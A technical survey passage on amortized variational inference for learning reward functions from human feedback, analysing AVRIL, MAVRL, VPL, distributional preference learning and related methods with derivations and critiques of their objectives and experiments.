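A reward encoder takes a state or an answer and outputs a distribution over its reward. AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method for learning from demonstrations, maps a state $s$ to the mean and variance of $R(s)$. MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, does the same for a state-action pair. *VRM* (2026), a version for language models, infers one latent variable from the prompt and another from the prompt and answer, and computes the reward from both.

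The feedback affects these encoders through the likelihood during training and is not one of their inputs. What the model learns from it is stored in the weights, so the output approximates $p(R(s) \mid D)$ for the one dataset $D$ that the network trained on. The network shares computation across states, but it is still fitted to a single feedback dataset, like Bou and colleagues' fit to a language model's objective. Chan and van der Schaar call their method analogous to a variational autoencoder, though not exactly one.

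The meaning of the reported variance depends partly on how often the training objective counts the KL term. Suppose the dataset contains ten choices of A over B. Bayes' rule uses the prior once and the likelihood ten times. If the objective instead sums a separate ELBO for each comparison, it also counts the KL term ten times, and the optimal posterior is the same as for one choice. The objective in *VRM* subtracts a KL term for both answers in every pair, so an answer that appears in ten pairs is penalized ten times. This is a valid bound for a model in which each comparison has its own latent variables, but the variance then describes one comparison and doesn't shrink when that comparison is repeated.

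The encoder's output also depends on where the objective applies the KL term. For a state that the feedback doesn't bear on, like option C in the earlier example, an exact posterior matches the prior. A reward encoder outputs a mean and variance there too, but training pulls them towards the prior only at the points where the program evaluates the KL term. Chan and van der Schaar approximate this term over a countable set of points. Anywhere else, the variance depends on how the network extrapolates.

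### User encoders

A user encoder takes one person's feedback and outputs a distribution over that person's tastes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, VPL. VPL represents tastes as a latent vector $z$, and a decoder $r(s, z)$ gives the reward of $s$ for a person with those tastes. In the language-model version, the encoder passes each of the person's labelled comparisons through the same small network, and a self-attention layer combines the results into a Gaussian over $z$.

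This is much closer to a variational autoencoder, because each person is a datapoint with their own latent variable. Training needs several comparisons from each of many people. The weights then encode how tastes generally show up in choices, and the network infers a particular person's tastes from the input.

The feedback can be comparisons between answers or responses to a survey. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) represents each comparison as the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the winner flips the sign, so the difference also encodes which answer was chosen. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers, starting from the encoder's output and then refining the estimate by optimization for that person.

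A user encoder's posterior describes uncertainty about who the user is, assuming that the decoder correctly predicts what such a person wants. It leaves out uncertainty about the decoder's weights, because VPL, like Kingma and Welling, applies variational inference to the latent variables but fits a single best value for the weights. Given a long list of comparisons, the posterior over $z$ may become very narrow. The reward $r(s, z)$ then has almost no spread, even for an answer on a topic that no training user judged.

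### Four new cases

The table shows what each design has to do when something new arrives after training.

| What is new | Reward encoder | User encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state or answer | One pass through the encoder | One pass through the decoder, with the same $z$ |
| A comparison | More training | One pass through the encoder with the longer list |
| A user | Training on that user's feedback | One pass, given a few of the user's comparisons |
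| A kind of feedback | A new likelihood, then more training | A new input format and likelihood, then more training |

A reward encoder benefits a company that collects one large dataset and then scores millions of answers. It saves no computation if the company wants to adapt to each customer, because every customer would need a training run. A user encoder can adapt to each customer with little computation, but only for people whose tastes resemble some mixture of those in the training data. It still outputs a Gaussian over $z$ for someone with a taste that no training user had, even though there may be no value of $z$ that describes them.

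A reward encoder, however, has the advantage when a new kind of feedback is added. It never takes feedback as input, so its design doesn't depend on whether the feedback consists of comparisons or emergency stops. Baur and colleagues write that any feedback with a likelihood can be added to the training objective without structural changes. A user encoder trained on comparisons needs a new way to take in star ratings, and it also has to learn what ratings reveal about $z$.

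*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the ICRM, a reward model that takes a pair of answers and up to 16 example comparisons in its prompt. It outputs a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for the probability that one answer is better. Changing the examples changes the model's judgment without retraining. With more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%.

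The concentration $\tau$ of that Beta distribution acts like a count of observations, and a larger $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower. Hong and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted outputs and a uniform prior, the training loss is lowest at $\tau = 2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a constant they choose. Their proof treats a pair whose winner is certain, but the same value is optimal when the winner is uncertain. The optimal $\tau$ therefore depends on the number of examples and not on their content, though their content can still move the mean. With $\lambda = 1$, sixteen examples give an optimal $\tau$ of 18 even if they have nothing to do with the pair in question.

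### A variance that describes disagreement

Some reward models have the same output head as a reward encoder without approximating a posterior at all. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give each answer $a$ a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. When people prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss is

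$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is plain maximum likelihood, with no prior and no KL term. The variance represents hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge is.

If half of all people love an answer and half hate it, a million comparisons will determine its average reward almost exactly. The epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, is then close to zero. The disagreement remains, and for a model that doesn't know who is asking, it is aleatoric, meaning that more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method targets this aleatoric uncertainty and that the distribution it learns need not converge to a point even with infinite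 data. However, nothing in the loss makes the variance large for an answer unlike any in the data.

The variance has no fixed unit either, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the loss unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore report the share of all variation in reward that the means account for. In their dataset, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both without labels indicating which was which.

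On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version of the new method that spreads probability over a grid of reward values did so 32% of the time when ranking by its mean, but only 13% when ranking by its 1st percentile. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Ranking by a low percentile worked because raters with different instructions disagreed about such answers, so the result is not evidence that the method can identify answers it has too little data to judge.

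With a user encoder, $z$ follows the prior before a person has given any feedback, and the spread of $r(s, z)$ reflects how much people differ about $s$. A few comparisons from that person then narrow the spread. This uncertainty is therefore epistemic when the model can get feedback from the person, though it is irreducible without that access. This is why Poddar and colleagues object that distributional preference learning cannot predict the reward for a particular user.

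### Policies as amortized inference

The word "amortized" also appears in work on policies, the rules by which agents choose actions. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, treat choosing an action as inference. They introduce an imaginary observation that the agent behaved optimally, with a likelihood proportional to $e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. For a single decision, the posterior over actions is

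$$p(a \mid s, \text{optimal}) \propto p(a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

A planner that runs a new search in every state performs per-example inference, whereas a policy network that maps any state directly to a distribution over actions performs amortized inference. The policy network's training objective is again a variational bound.

A reward model infers a reward from feedback, while the policy uses the same mathematics to infer an action from a reward. For a single decision with equal prior probabilities, the policy follows the Boltzmann-rational formula with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. If the rewards are known to be 1 and 0, it takes the better action 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, and the randomness comes entirely from the temperature $\alpha$. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't necessarily affect the policy. If the better action's reward had a posterior mean of 1 and a standard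 deviation of 2, a policy trained on posterior means would still choose that action 73% of the time.

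## A posterior over the reward of each state, learned from demonstrations

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) for settings like intensive care, where hospitals record what doctors did but nobody may test a half-trained policy on patients. The method learns from the records alone, without a simulator or a model of how patients respond. Each record is a transition $(s, a, s', a')$ made up of a state, the expert's action in it, the next state, and the expert's next action.

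The reward encoder is a network with weights $\phi$ that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ for the reward at each point:

$$q_\phi(R(s,a)) = \mathcal N(\mu, v).$$

The prior at every point is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder's input can be the state alone or the state and the action. Chan and van der Schaar expect a state-only reward to give a better policy, because the policy then has to account for where each action leads. With a state-action reward, some of that information ends up in the reward instead.

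### Why the gradient cannot pass through the action values

With the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, the ELBO for demonstrations is

$$\mathbb E_{q_\phi}\left[\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the long-run value of an action under reward $R$ if the demonstrator then continues as usual. The reparameterization trick needs the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\phi$, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

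$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial Q_R}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_R}{\partial R}\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial \phi}.$$

The first and last factors are easy to compute. The middle one measures how the value of every action changes when the reward of one state changes. If the policy stays fixed, the derivative of $Q_R(s,a)$ with respect to the reward of a state $x$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $x$ after taking $a$ in $s$. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, we can compute these derivatives with linear algebra. AVRIL can't use this method because it doesn't have the transition probabilities, and because a patient's vital signs are continuous, so the set of states isn't finite.

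A program could instead train a second network to estimate $Q_R$ for each sampled reward and differentiate through that training. The derivative would have to go back through many gradient steps, each of which depends on the one before. Training a network for each reward would also restore the inner loop that makes Monte Carlo sampling slow. Chan and van der Schaar reject the idea as "extremely impractical".

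### Two networks and a consistency constraint

AVRIL uses a single action-value network $Q_\theta$ and trains it once, alongside the encoder. The Bellman equation, which the ValueWalk sampler also uses to compute rewards from action values, connects the two networks. It gives each recorded transition an implied reward,

$$\delta = Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a').$$

If the network gives a value of 5 to the expert's action and 4 to the next one, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied reward $\delta$ is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$. The constraint keeps the average of $-\log q_\phi(\delta)$ below a threshold, so that implied rewards are sufficiently likely under the encoder's distribution. If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the log density is −0.55 at an implied reward of 1.4, which is a good match, and −8.2 at 3.

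Chan and van der Schaar turn the constraint into a third term with a weight $\lambda$. The final objective, which training maximizes over both sets of weights, is

$$\mathcal F(\phi,\theta) = \sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\left[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q_\phi(\delta)\right].$$

The first term depends only on $\theta$. On its own it is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions. Adding the same constant to the values of all actions in a state doesn't change this term, so cloning leaves their overall level arbitrary. The KL term depends only on $\phi$ and pulls every reward distribution towards the prior.

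The last term, temporal-difference consistency, depends on both networks. It moves the encoder's distribution towards the implied rewards, and the action values towards ones whose implied rewards are likely under the encoder. It also determines the level of the action values in each state, because adding a constant to all of a state's action values changes the implied rewards of the transitions into and out of that state.

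Each training step samples a batch of transitions, scales the sum over the batch up to the full dataset, and updates both networks along the gradient. The trained $Q_\theta$ then serves as the imitating policy. On three simulated control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL converges in one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took hours.

### How the objective departs from the ELBO

The ELBO averages the likelihood over rewards drawn from $q_\phi$. AVRIL's objective instead computes the likelihood from a single function, $Q_\theta$, without sampling rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimization "theoretically suspect", since action values are defined for a particular reward and a single $Q_\theta$ cannot represent a distribution of them. They aim for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

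As a result, the demonstrations affect the encoder only through the implied rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, the best encoder would output the prior everywhere, and the policy would be a plain behavioural clone. A wide distribution lowers the expected log-likelihood in an ELBO because some of its draws explain the feedback badly, whereas in AVRIL the width matters only through the density at each transition's implied reward.

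That density has no upper limit. If the encoder's mean equals the implied reward and its variance $v$ shrinks towards zero, the consistency term grows as $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln v$, while the KL penalty grows as $-\frac12 \ln v$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the consistency term grows faster than the penalty and the objective grows without limit, so it cannot be a lower bound on the log evidence.

Conditioning on one set of action values is also a problem. With known transition probabilities, the Bellman equation determines the reward exactly from the action values, so a posterior that took $Q_\theta$ as given would have no variance. An exact posterior over rewards is wide because many sets of action values fit the demonstrations. AVRIL leaves out that source of uncertainty, and the variance of its posterior depends on the balance between the KL term and the consistency term.

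Later systems use the same construction. MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, keeps the consistency term and weights it separately. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL to language models.

### An earlier autoencoder that predicted the next state

*CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) treats the reward as the latent variable of an autoencoder. The encoder takes the state, the action and the next state, and outputs a Gaussian over the reward. The decoder takes the state, the action and a sampled reward, and reconstructs the next state. Kusari replaces the KL term with a kernel-based distance between samples of the latent variable and samples from the prior, because the KL term did not converge in practice.

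The likelihood here describes how the environment behaves, whereas AVRIL's describes what the expert chooses. If a robot tries to go forward and sometimes slips left or right, the most useful latent variable for predicting where it ends up is the direction of the slip, whatever the expert wanted. If the robot never slips, the state and action already determine the next state, so the decoder needs no latent variable. The loss also doesn't fix the sign of the reward, because reversing the sign of every reward and adjusting the decoder to match gives the same loss.

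Kusari nevertheless reports good results. On a 10-by-10 grid with coloured objects, the learned reward map was closer to the true map than those from three other methods. On a pendulum task, a model trained on 25 trajectories had an average error near zero on five others. The objective gives no reason to expect these results, and large errors in opposite directions can average to near zero.

### What the KL term does to the implied reward

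Chan and van der Schaar prove a proposition about AVRIL's KL term. Suppose that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward of every transition. With a standard normal prior, the closed form of the Gaussian KL divergence then gives

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\left[\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)^2 + g(v)\right], \qquad g(v) = \tfrac12(v - 1 - \ln v).$$

The KL term thus becomes a penalty on the square of the implied reward. Earlier imitation methods added a penalty on implied rewards by hand so that the cloned policy would account for what happens next, whereas AVRIL's penalty comes from the prior. Without this penalty, the reward could adapt to whatever values the policy network had.

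The squared penalty mainly shrinks large rewards, although Chan and van der Schaar describe it as encouraging sparsity. Two transitions with implied rewards of 2 and 0 have a total penalty of 2, while two with rewards of 1 each have a total penalty of 1. On its own, the penalty therefore favours spreading a reward over several steps rather than concentrating it in one.

### A variance that does not depend on the number of visits

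The following is a calculation from the published objective, not a result that Chan and van der Schaar report. Suppose that the expert visits a state and takes the same action there $n$ times, that the action values stay fixed, and that the implied reward is 0 on every visit. The encoder can choose the mean and variance for this point freely. The best mean is 0, and the part of the objective that depends on the variance is

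$$n\left[-\tfrac12(v - 1 - \ln v) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln(2\pi v)\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac n2\left[-1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{v}\right] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 1 - \lambda \quad\text{for } \lambda < 1.$$

The objective includes the KL term once per transition, as does the sum in the proof of the proposition, so the number of visits multiplies the whole expression and cancels. When $\lambda \geq 1$, the variance shrinks to zero.

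For comparison, if every visit gave a direct reading of the reward with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the exact posterior variance after $n$ visits would be $1/(1+n)$.

| Visits | AVRIL's best variance, $\lambda = 0.1$ | AVRIL's best variance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Posterior variance from noisy readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

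Demonstrations are less informative than direct readings, but an exact posterior still narrows in the directions that they do constrain.

The mean has the same problem, because the prior's pull on it does not weaken with more visits. If the implied reward is 1 on every visit and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best mean is 0.40 and the best variance is 0.74, whether the state is visited once or a thousand times. The example also shows that the proposition's assumption generally fails at the optimum, since the encoder's mean is well below the implied reward.

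Including the KL term only once per state, as Bayes' rule would, does not fix the variance. With an implied reward of 0, the best variance after $n$ visits becomes $1 - n\lambda$, which reaches zero at the tenth visit when $\lambda = 0.1$. The consistency term would then be too strong, because it increases the density at a single reward value instead of measuring how well different rewards explain the expert's choices.

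If the environment is random, the implied reward varies between visits because the next state does. Suppose the implied reward has mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The best posterior variance $v$ then satisfies $v = 1 - \lambda + \lambda\tau^2/v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau^2 = 4$, $v$ is 1.69, which is larger than the prior variance. This part of the variance is aleatoric because it comes from the environment's randomness.

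Chan and van der Schaar's evidence about the uncertainty is a figure for a grid world with a known reward. The standard deviation looks generally higher in squares the expert visited less often, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. The calculation also predicts a contrast, but only between visited and unvisited squares. The variance goes to $1-\lambda$ in visited squares and stays at the prior, or at its starting value, in unvisited ones. Intermediate values could arise if training stops early, because rarely visited squares contribute less to the gradient. A better test would compare squares with one visit and squares with a hundred visits after training has converged.

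### Intensive care and three control tasks

The main experiment uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients with one record per day. In one version, the policy chooses whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In the other, it also chooses whether to give antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. The true reward is unknown, so Chan and van der Schaar measure how often each policy chooses the same action as the clinicians in held-out records. All methods use networks of the same size. The most accurate of the other methods is energy-based distribution matching, which also learns to imitate from records alone.

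| Method | Accuracy, ventilator | Accuracy, ventilator and antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| AVRIL | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 71.8% |

Behavioural cloning is AVRIL's objective without the second and third terms, so those terms account for the policy's gain of 5.4 points on the harder task. For the last row, Chan and van der Schaar treated the learned reward as the true one and trained a new action-value network on the same records. This network matched the clinicians about as well as the rival methods did, so the learned reward contains information about their decisions.

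The learned reward for ventilation rises steeply as an otherwise average patient's blood oxygen falls below average. With a linear model in place of the encoder, blood pressure had the largest effect. Both findings are medically plausible. But agreement with clinicians doesn't show that patients would do better, and the accuracy figures come from policies that don't use the reward's variance.

The control tasks are CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). Each method learned from 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories, thinned to every fifth or twentieth step, and then played 300 test episodes. Chan and van der Schaar repeated this ten times with different trajectories. AVRIL reached the expert's level on all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than the specialized imitation methods.

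Bajgar and colleagues repeated this setup with ValueWalk, which reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations. With more trajectories, AVRIL's predictions of held-out expert actions also tended to become less certain, whereas ValueWalk's became more certain. AVRIL made confident errors when trained on a single LunarLander trajectory. Its average log-probability for the expert's action was about −10, while random guessing among the four actions would score −1.4.

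### Comparisons with sampled posteriors

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL's posterior with Monte Carlo samples from the exact one, which is possible in small grid worlds. Their grid had nine squares, including a goal worth 10 and an obstacle worth −30. AVRIL's distributions were much too narrow in several squares, and the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single action-value function.

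The expert never entered the obstacle, and under the exact posterior, the detour around it is evidence that the obstacle is bad. AVRIL's objective contains only recorded transitions, so the encoder learned nothing about that square and rated its reward no worse than most others. A modified AVRIL that is given the transition probabilities and applies the KL and consistency terms everywhere corrected this error, but its posterior was still too narrow.

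In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues tested the modified version on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They used separate grids to choose the $\lambda$ that brought AVRIL closest to the exact posterior. AVRIL's 90% intervals still contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 90% for QVIRL, the team's own variational method. QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian to the action values and computes the reward distribution from it. Its result is evidence that a Gaussian approximation can work here if it includes the uncertainty about action values.

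In the same experiment, retraining on the learned reward worked less well than it did with the intensive-care data. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, the policy that maximized AVRIL's mean reward scored −22, against 71 for QVIRL and 75 for ValueWalk. The intensive-care result may have been better because that policy was trained and scored on the same kind of states as those in the clinicians' records, whereas the grid policy had to act everywhere, including in squares that no demonstration reached.

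The learned posterior depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$, and Bajgar and colleagues note that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing it. On another nine-square grid, where the standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 gave roughly the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five squares, and at 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight.

The published objective should not collapse at such small weights. Its optimal variance is at least $1-\lambda$ times the prior variance, so the standard deviation here should be at least 59 at $\lambda = 0.2$. The modified program either stopped before reaching the optimum or weighted the terms differently. For example, it may have counted the KL term once per state and the consistency term once per action. Because the grid has five actions and its reward depends only on the state, the optimal variance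 with implied rewards near zero would then be $1 - 5\lambda$ times the prior variance, and the collapse would begin at $\lambda = 0.2$.

A variance that hardly changes with new visits is also a poor guide to which demonstration to request next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable when tried for this purpose. In the 2026 experiments, a learner could choose the starting square of up to 30 further demonstrations. It improved almost as fast with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after ten.

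## One reward posterior from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops

AVRIL learns from demonstrations alone. MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, keeps AVRIL's two networks and trains them on four types of feedback at once, each of which leaves different gaps. Demonstrations provide little information about places the expert never went, comparisons and ratings don't show how to do better, and an emergency stop shows that something went wrong but not what would have been right.

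### Feedback as a choice among options

To combine the types, MAVRL needs a likelihood for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe. They treat a piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, where each option $c$ stands for a trajectory $\xi_c$ of the robot. The person chooses $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\xi_{c'})}},$$

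where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward, or return, of a trajectory. With two trajectories as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have shown.

Jeon and colleagues model switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. If staying put has a return of 0 and continuing has a return of −3, a person with $\beta = 1$ presses the button 95% of the time. The robot can therefore infer from the press that its plan was probably bad.

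If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, and each type can have its own $\beta$. Jeon and colleagues point out that this product leaves out some information, because people also choose which type of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off instead of nudging its arm has probably seen a problem that a nudge would not fix.

### Ratings

Baur and colleagues model ratings with the ordered logit, a standard model for graded answers. The rater perceives the return of a trajectory plus a random error and reports the interval in which the total falls. With cutpoints $\psi_1 < \psi_2 < \dots$ between the intervals, the probability of rating $k$ is

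$$P(y = k \mid \xi, R) = \sigma\big(\psi_k - R(\xi)\big) - \sigma\big(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi)\big).$$

The lowest interval extends down to minus infinity and the highest up to infinity, so that the probabilities sum to one. For a five-star scale with cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the model gives:

| Return | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
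| 2 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 88% |

A trajectory $\xi$ gets five stars with probability $\sigma(R(\xi) - 3)$, which is also the probability that it wins a comparison against a trajectory with a return of 3. Trajectories with returns of 8 and 10 both get five stars more than 99% of the time, so a five-star rating barely distinguishes them.

MAVRL learns the cutpoints during training, so the ratings alone can't determine the absolute level of the returns, as they would with fixed cutpoints. Adding the same constant to every return and every cutpoint leaves the probability of every rating unchanged. The level therefore depends on the prior and the other feedback.

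The model also assumes that the cutpoints stay fixed. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish an agent relative to what they expected of it. A rater like that becomes stricter as the agent improves, so the same trajectory could earn four stars at first and two later.

### Stops

MAVRL's model of stops departs from Jeon and colleagues' recipe. It starts from the shortfall of each action, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available:

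$$\Delta_t = \max_b Q^*_R(s_t, b) - Q^*_R(s_t, a_t).$$

The hazard at step $\tau$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent there, given no earlier stop. It rises with the accumulated shortfall:

$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\Big(-\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\,\Delta_t\Big).$$

A larger $\kappa$ means a stricter supervisor, and a $\rho$ below 1 makes old mistakes count less. The probability of a first stop at step $\tau$ is $h_\tau$ times the probability of no stop before it. With $\kappa = \rho = 0.5$ and an agent whose actions get steadily worse, the numbers are:

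| Step | Shortfall | Accumulated shortfall | Hazard | Chance that the first stop comes here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The remaining 0.17 is the probability that the supervisor never intervenes. This is the likelihood of a segment without a stop, so uninterrupted behaviour also counts as evidence that the actions were reasonable.

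The two models make different predictions about a robot that has driven perfectly so far and plans to hit a wall, but could still turn. Under the hazard model, the robot's shortfall is zero, so the supervisor doesn't intervene yet. Under Jeon and colleagues' model, the supervisor compares stopping with crashing and very probably presses the button. I expect real supervisors to do some of both, but Baur and colleagues test the hazard model only on stops they simulated from it.

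### One training step

Each training step combines the four likelihoods as follows:

1. Draw a batch from each feedback dataset.
2. For the comparisons and ratings, compute the encoder's mean and variance for every transition, draw rewards with the reparameterization trick, and add them up along each trajectory.
3. Put these sampled returns into the Bradley–Terry and ordered-logit likelihoods.
4. For the demonstrations and stops, put the outputs of the action-value network $Q_\phi$ into the Boltzmann and hazard likelihoods.
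5. Add the KL term and AVRIL's temporal-difference term, and update the encoder, $Q_\phi$ and the cutpoints together.

Only comparisons and ratings train the encoder directly, so only they penalize a reward distribution that is too wide to explain the feedback. Demonstrations and stops train it indirectly, through the temporal-difference term, and Baur and colleagues report that this term needs a non-zero weight for both.

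That term causes a difficulty in MAVRL that hardly arises in AVRIL. The implied reward, $Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$, depends on the next recorded action $a'$, which in AVRIL an expert chose. In MAVRL's grid experiments, many transitions come from comparison and rating segments in which a policy moved at random. Suppose that $Q_\phi$ equals the optimal action values and that the environment is deterministic. The Bellman equation then gives

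$$Q^*_R(s,a) - \gamma\, Q^*_R(s',a') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Delta(s',a'),$$

so the implied reward is too high by the discounted shortfall of the next action. If that action is 2 worse than the best one and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 1.8. The network therefore cannot match both the optimal values that the demonstration and stop likelihoods assume and the true rewards on random segments. This follows from the published objective, and its practical effect is unknown.

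### Whether the types need weights

Earlier methods often train on a weighted sum of losses, one for each type of feedback, and somebody has to choose the weights. Baur and colleagues write that MAVRL removes this choice. They give the example of a dataset with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, for which any weights would be arbitrary.

Bayes' rule does remove the choice. Because the likelihoods multiply, their logarithms add, and every piece of feedback enters with a weight of one. MAVRL's published objective instead averages the log-likelihood within each type:

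$$\underbrace{\sum_m \sum_{y \in D_m} \log p(y \mid R)}_{\text{Bayes' rule}} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{1}{N_m} \sum_{y \in D_m} \log p(y \mid R)}_{\text{MAVRL's objective}},$$

where $D_m$ contains the $N_m$ items of type $m$. In the example, the single demonstration gets as much weight as all 25 comparisons together. A suitable KL weight can undo the average for one type, but not for several types of different sizes.

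The averaged objective can reverse a preference. Suppose a judge compares option A with a reference whose return is 0 and prefers A in 70 of 100 comparisons. Four other people rate A as good or bad, with the cutpoint at 0, and only one rates it good. If $\beta = 1$ and A's return is $R$, a win and a good rating each have probability $\sigma(R)$. All 104 judgments therefore count equally under Bayes' rule, and the likelihood peaks at $R = 0.77$. The averaged objective gives the four ratings the same total weight as the 100 comparisons, so its peak is at $R = -0.10$, which puts A below the reference.

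An implementation could correct this by multiplying each average by $N_m$. The published objective has no such factor, but the appendix lists an "importance-weighting toggle" among the settings that Baur and colleagues tuned. If the toggle rescales the feedback types, they chose the weighting in each experiment through a search over settings.

Baur and colleagues write that the objective does not depend on the order or frequency of batches of each feedback type. The order should make little difference, but drawing batches of ratings twice as often doubles their weight in the gradient unless the program corrects for it. They criticize an earlier robotics method for letting sampling rates determine each type's influence.

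Baur and colleagues still tune two coefficients, the weights on the KL and temporal-difference terms, which they describe as regularization. But demonstrations and stops reach the encoder only through the temporal-difference term, so its weight partly determines how much these types of feedback count relative to the others. Their code's documentation lists 66 tuning studies for the main results, which matches one study for each of 11 feedback combinations in each of six environments.

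The assumed reliability of each feedback type also acts as a weight. Near a reward difference of zero, the information in one comparison is proportional to $\beta^2$, so a comparison from a judge with an assumed $\beta$ of 5 counts 25 times as much as one from a judge with an assumed $\beta$ of 1. Baur and colleagues write in a lay summary that the model "figures out for itself how much each feedback type should count". It could do that if it inferred the reliabilities, which they mention as an option, but if the values are fixed, the modeller has already decided much of the weighting. Choosing $\beta$ is still better than choosing a loss weight, because experiments can measure how reliable people are.

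### Returns in six environments

The experiments use three small grid worlds (`grid_cliff`, `grid_sparse` and `grid_trap`) and the three control tasks on which Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL. The feedback budgets were:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each grid | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot, CartPole | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
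| LunarLander | 256 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

Baur and colleagues trained a new policy on each learned reward and scored it with the true reward. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. That second policy is only approximately optimal, so scores can exceed 100. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
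| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `grid_cliff` | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| `grid_sparse` | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
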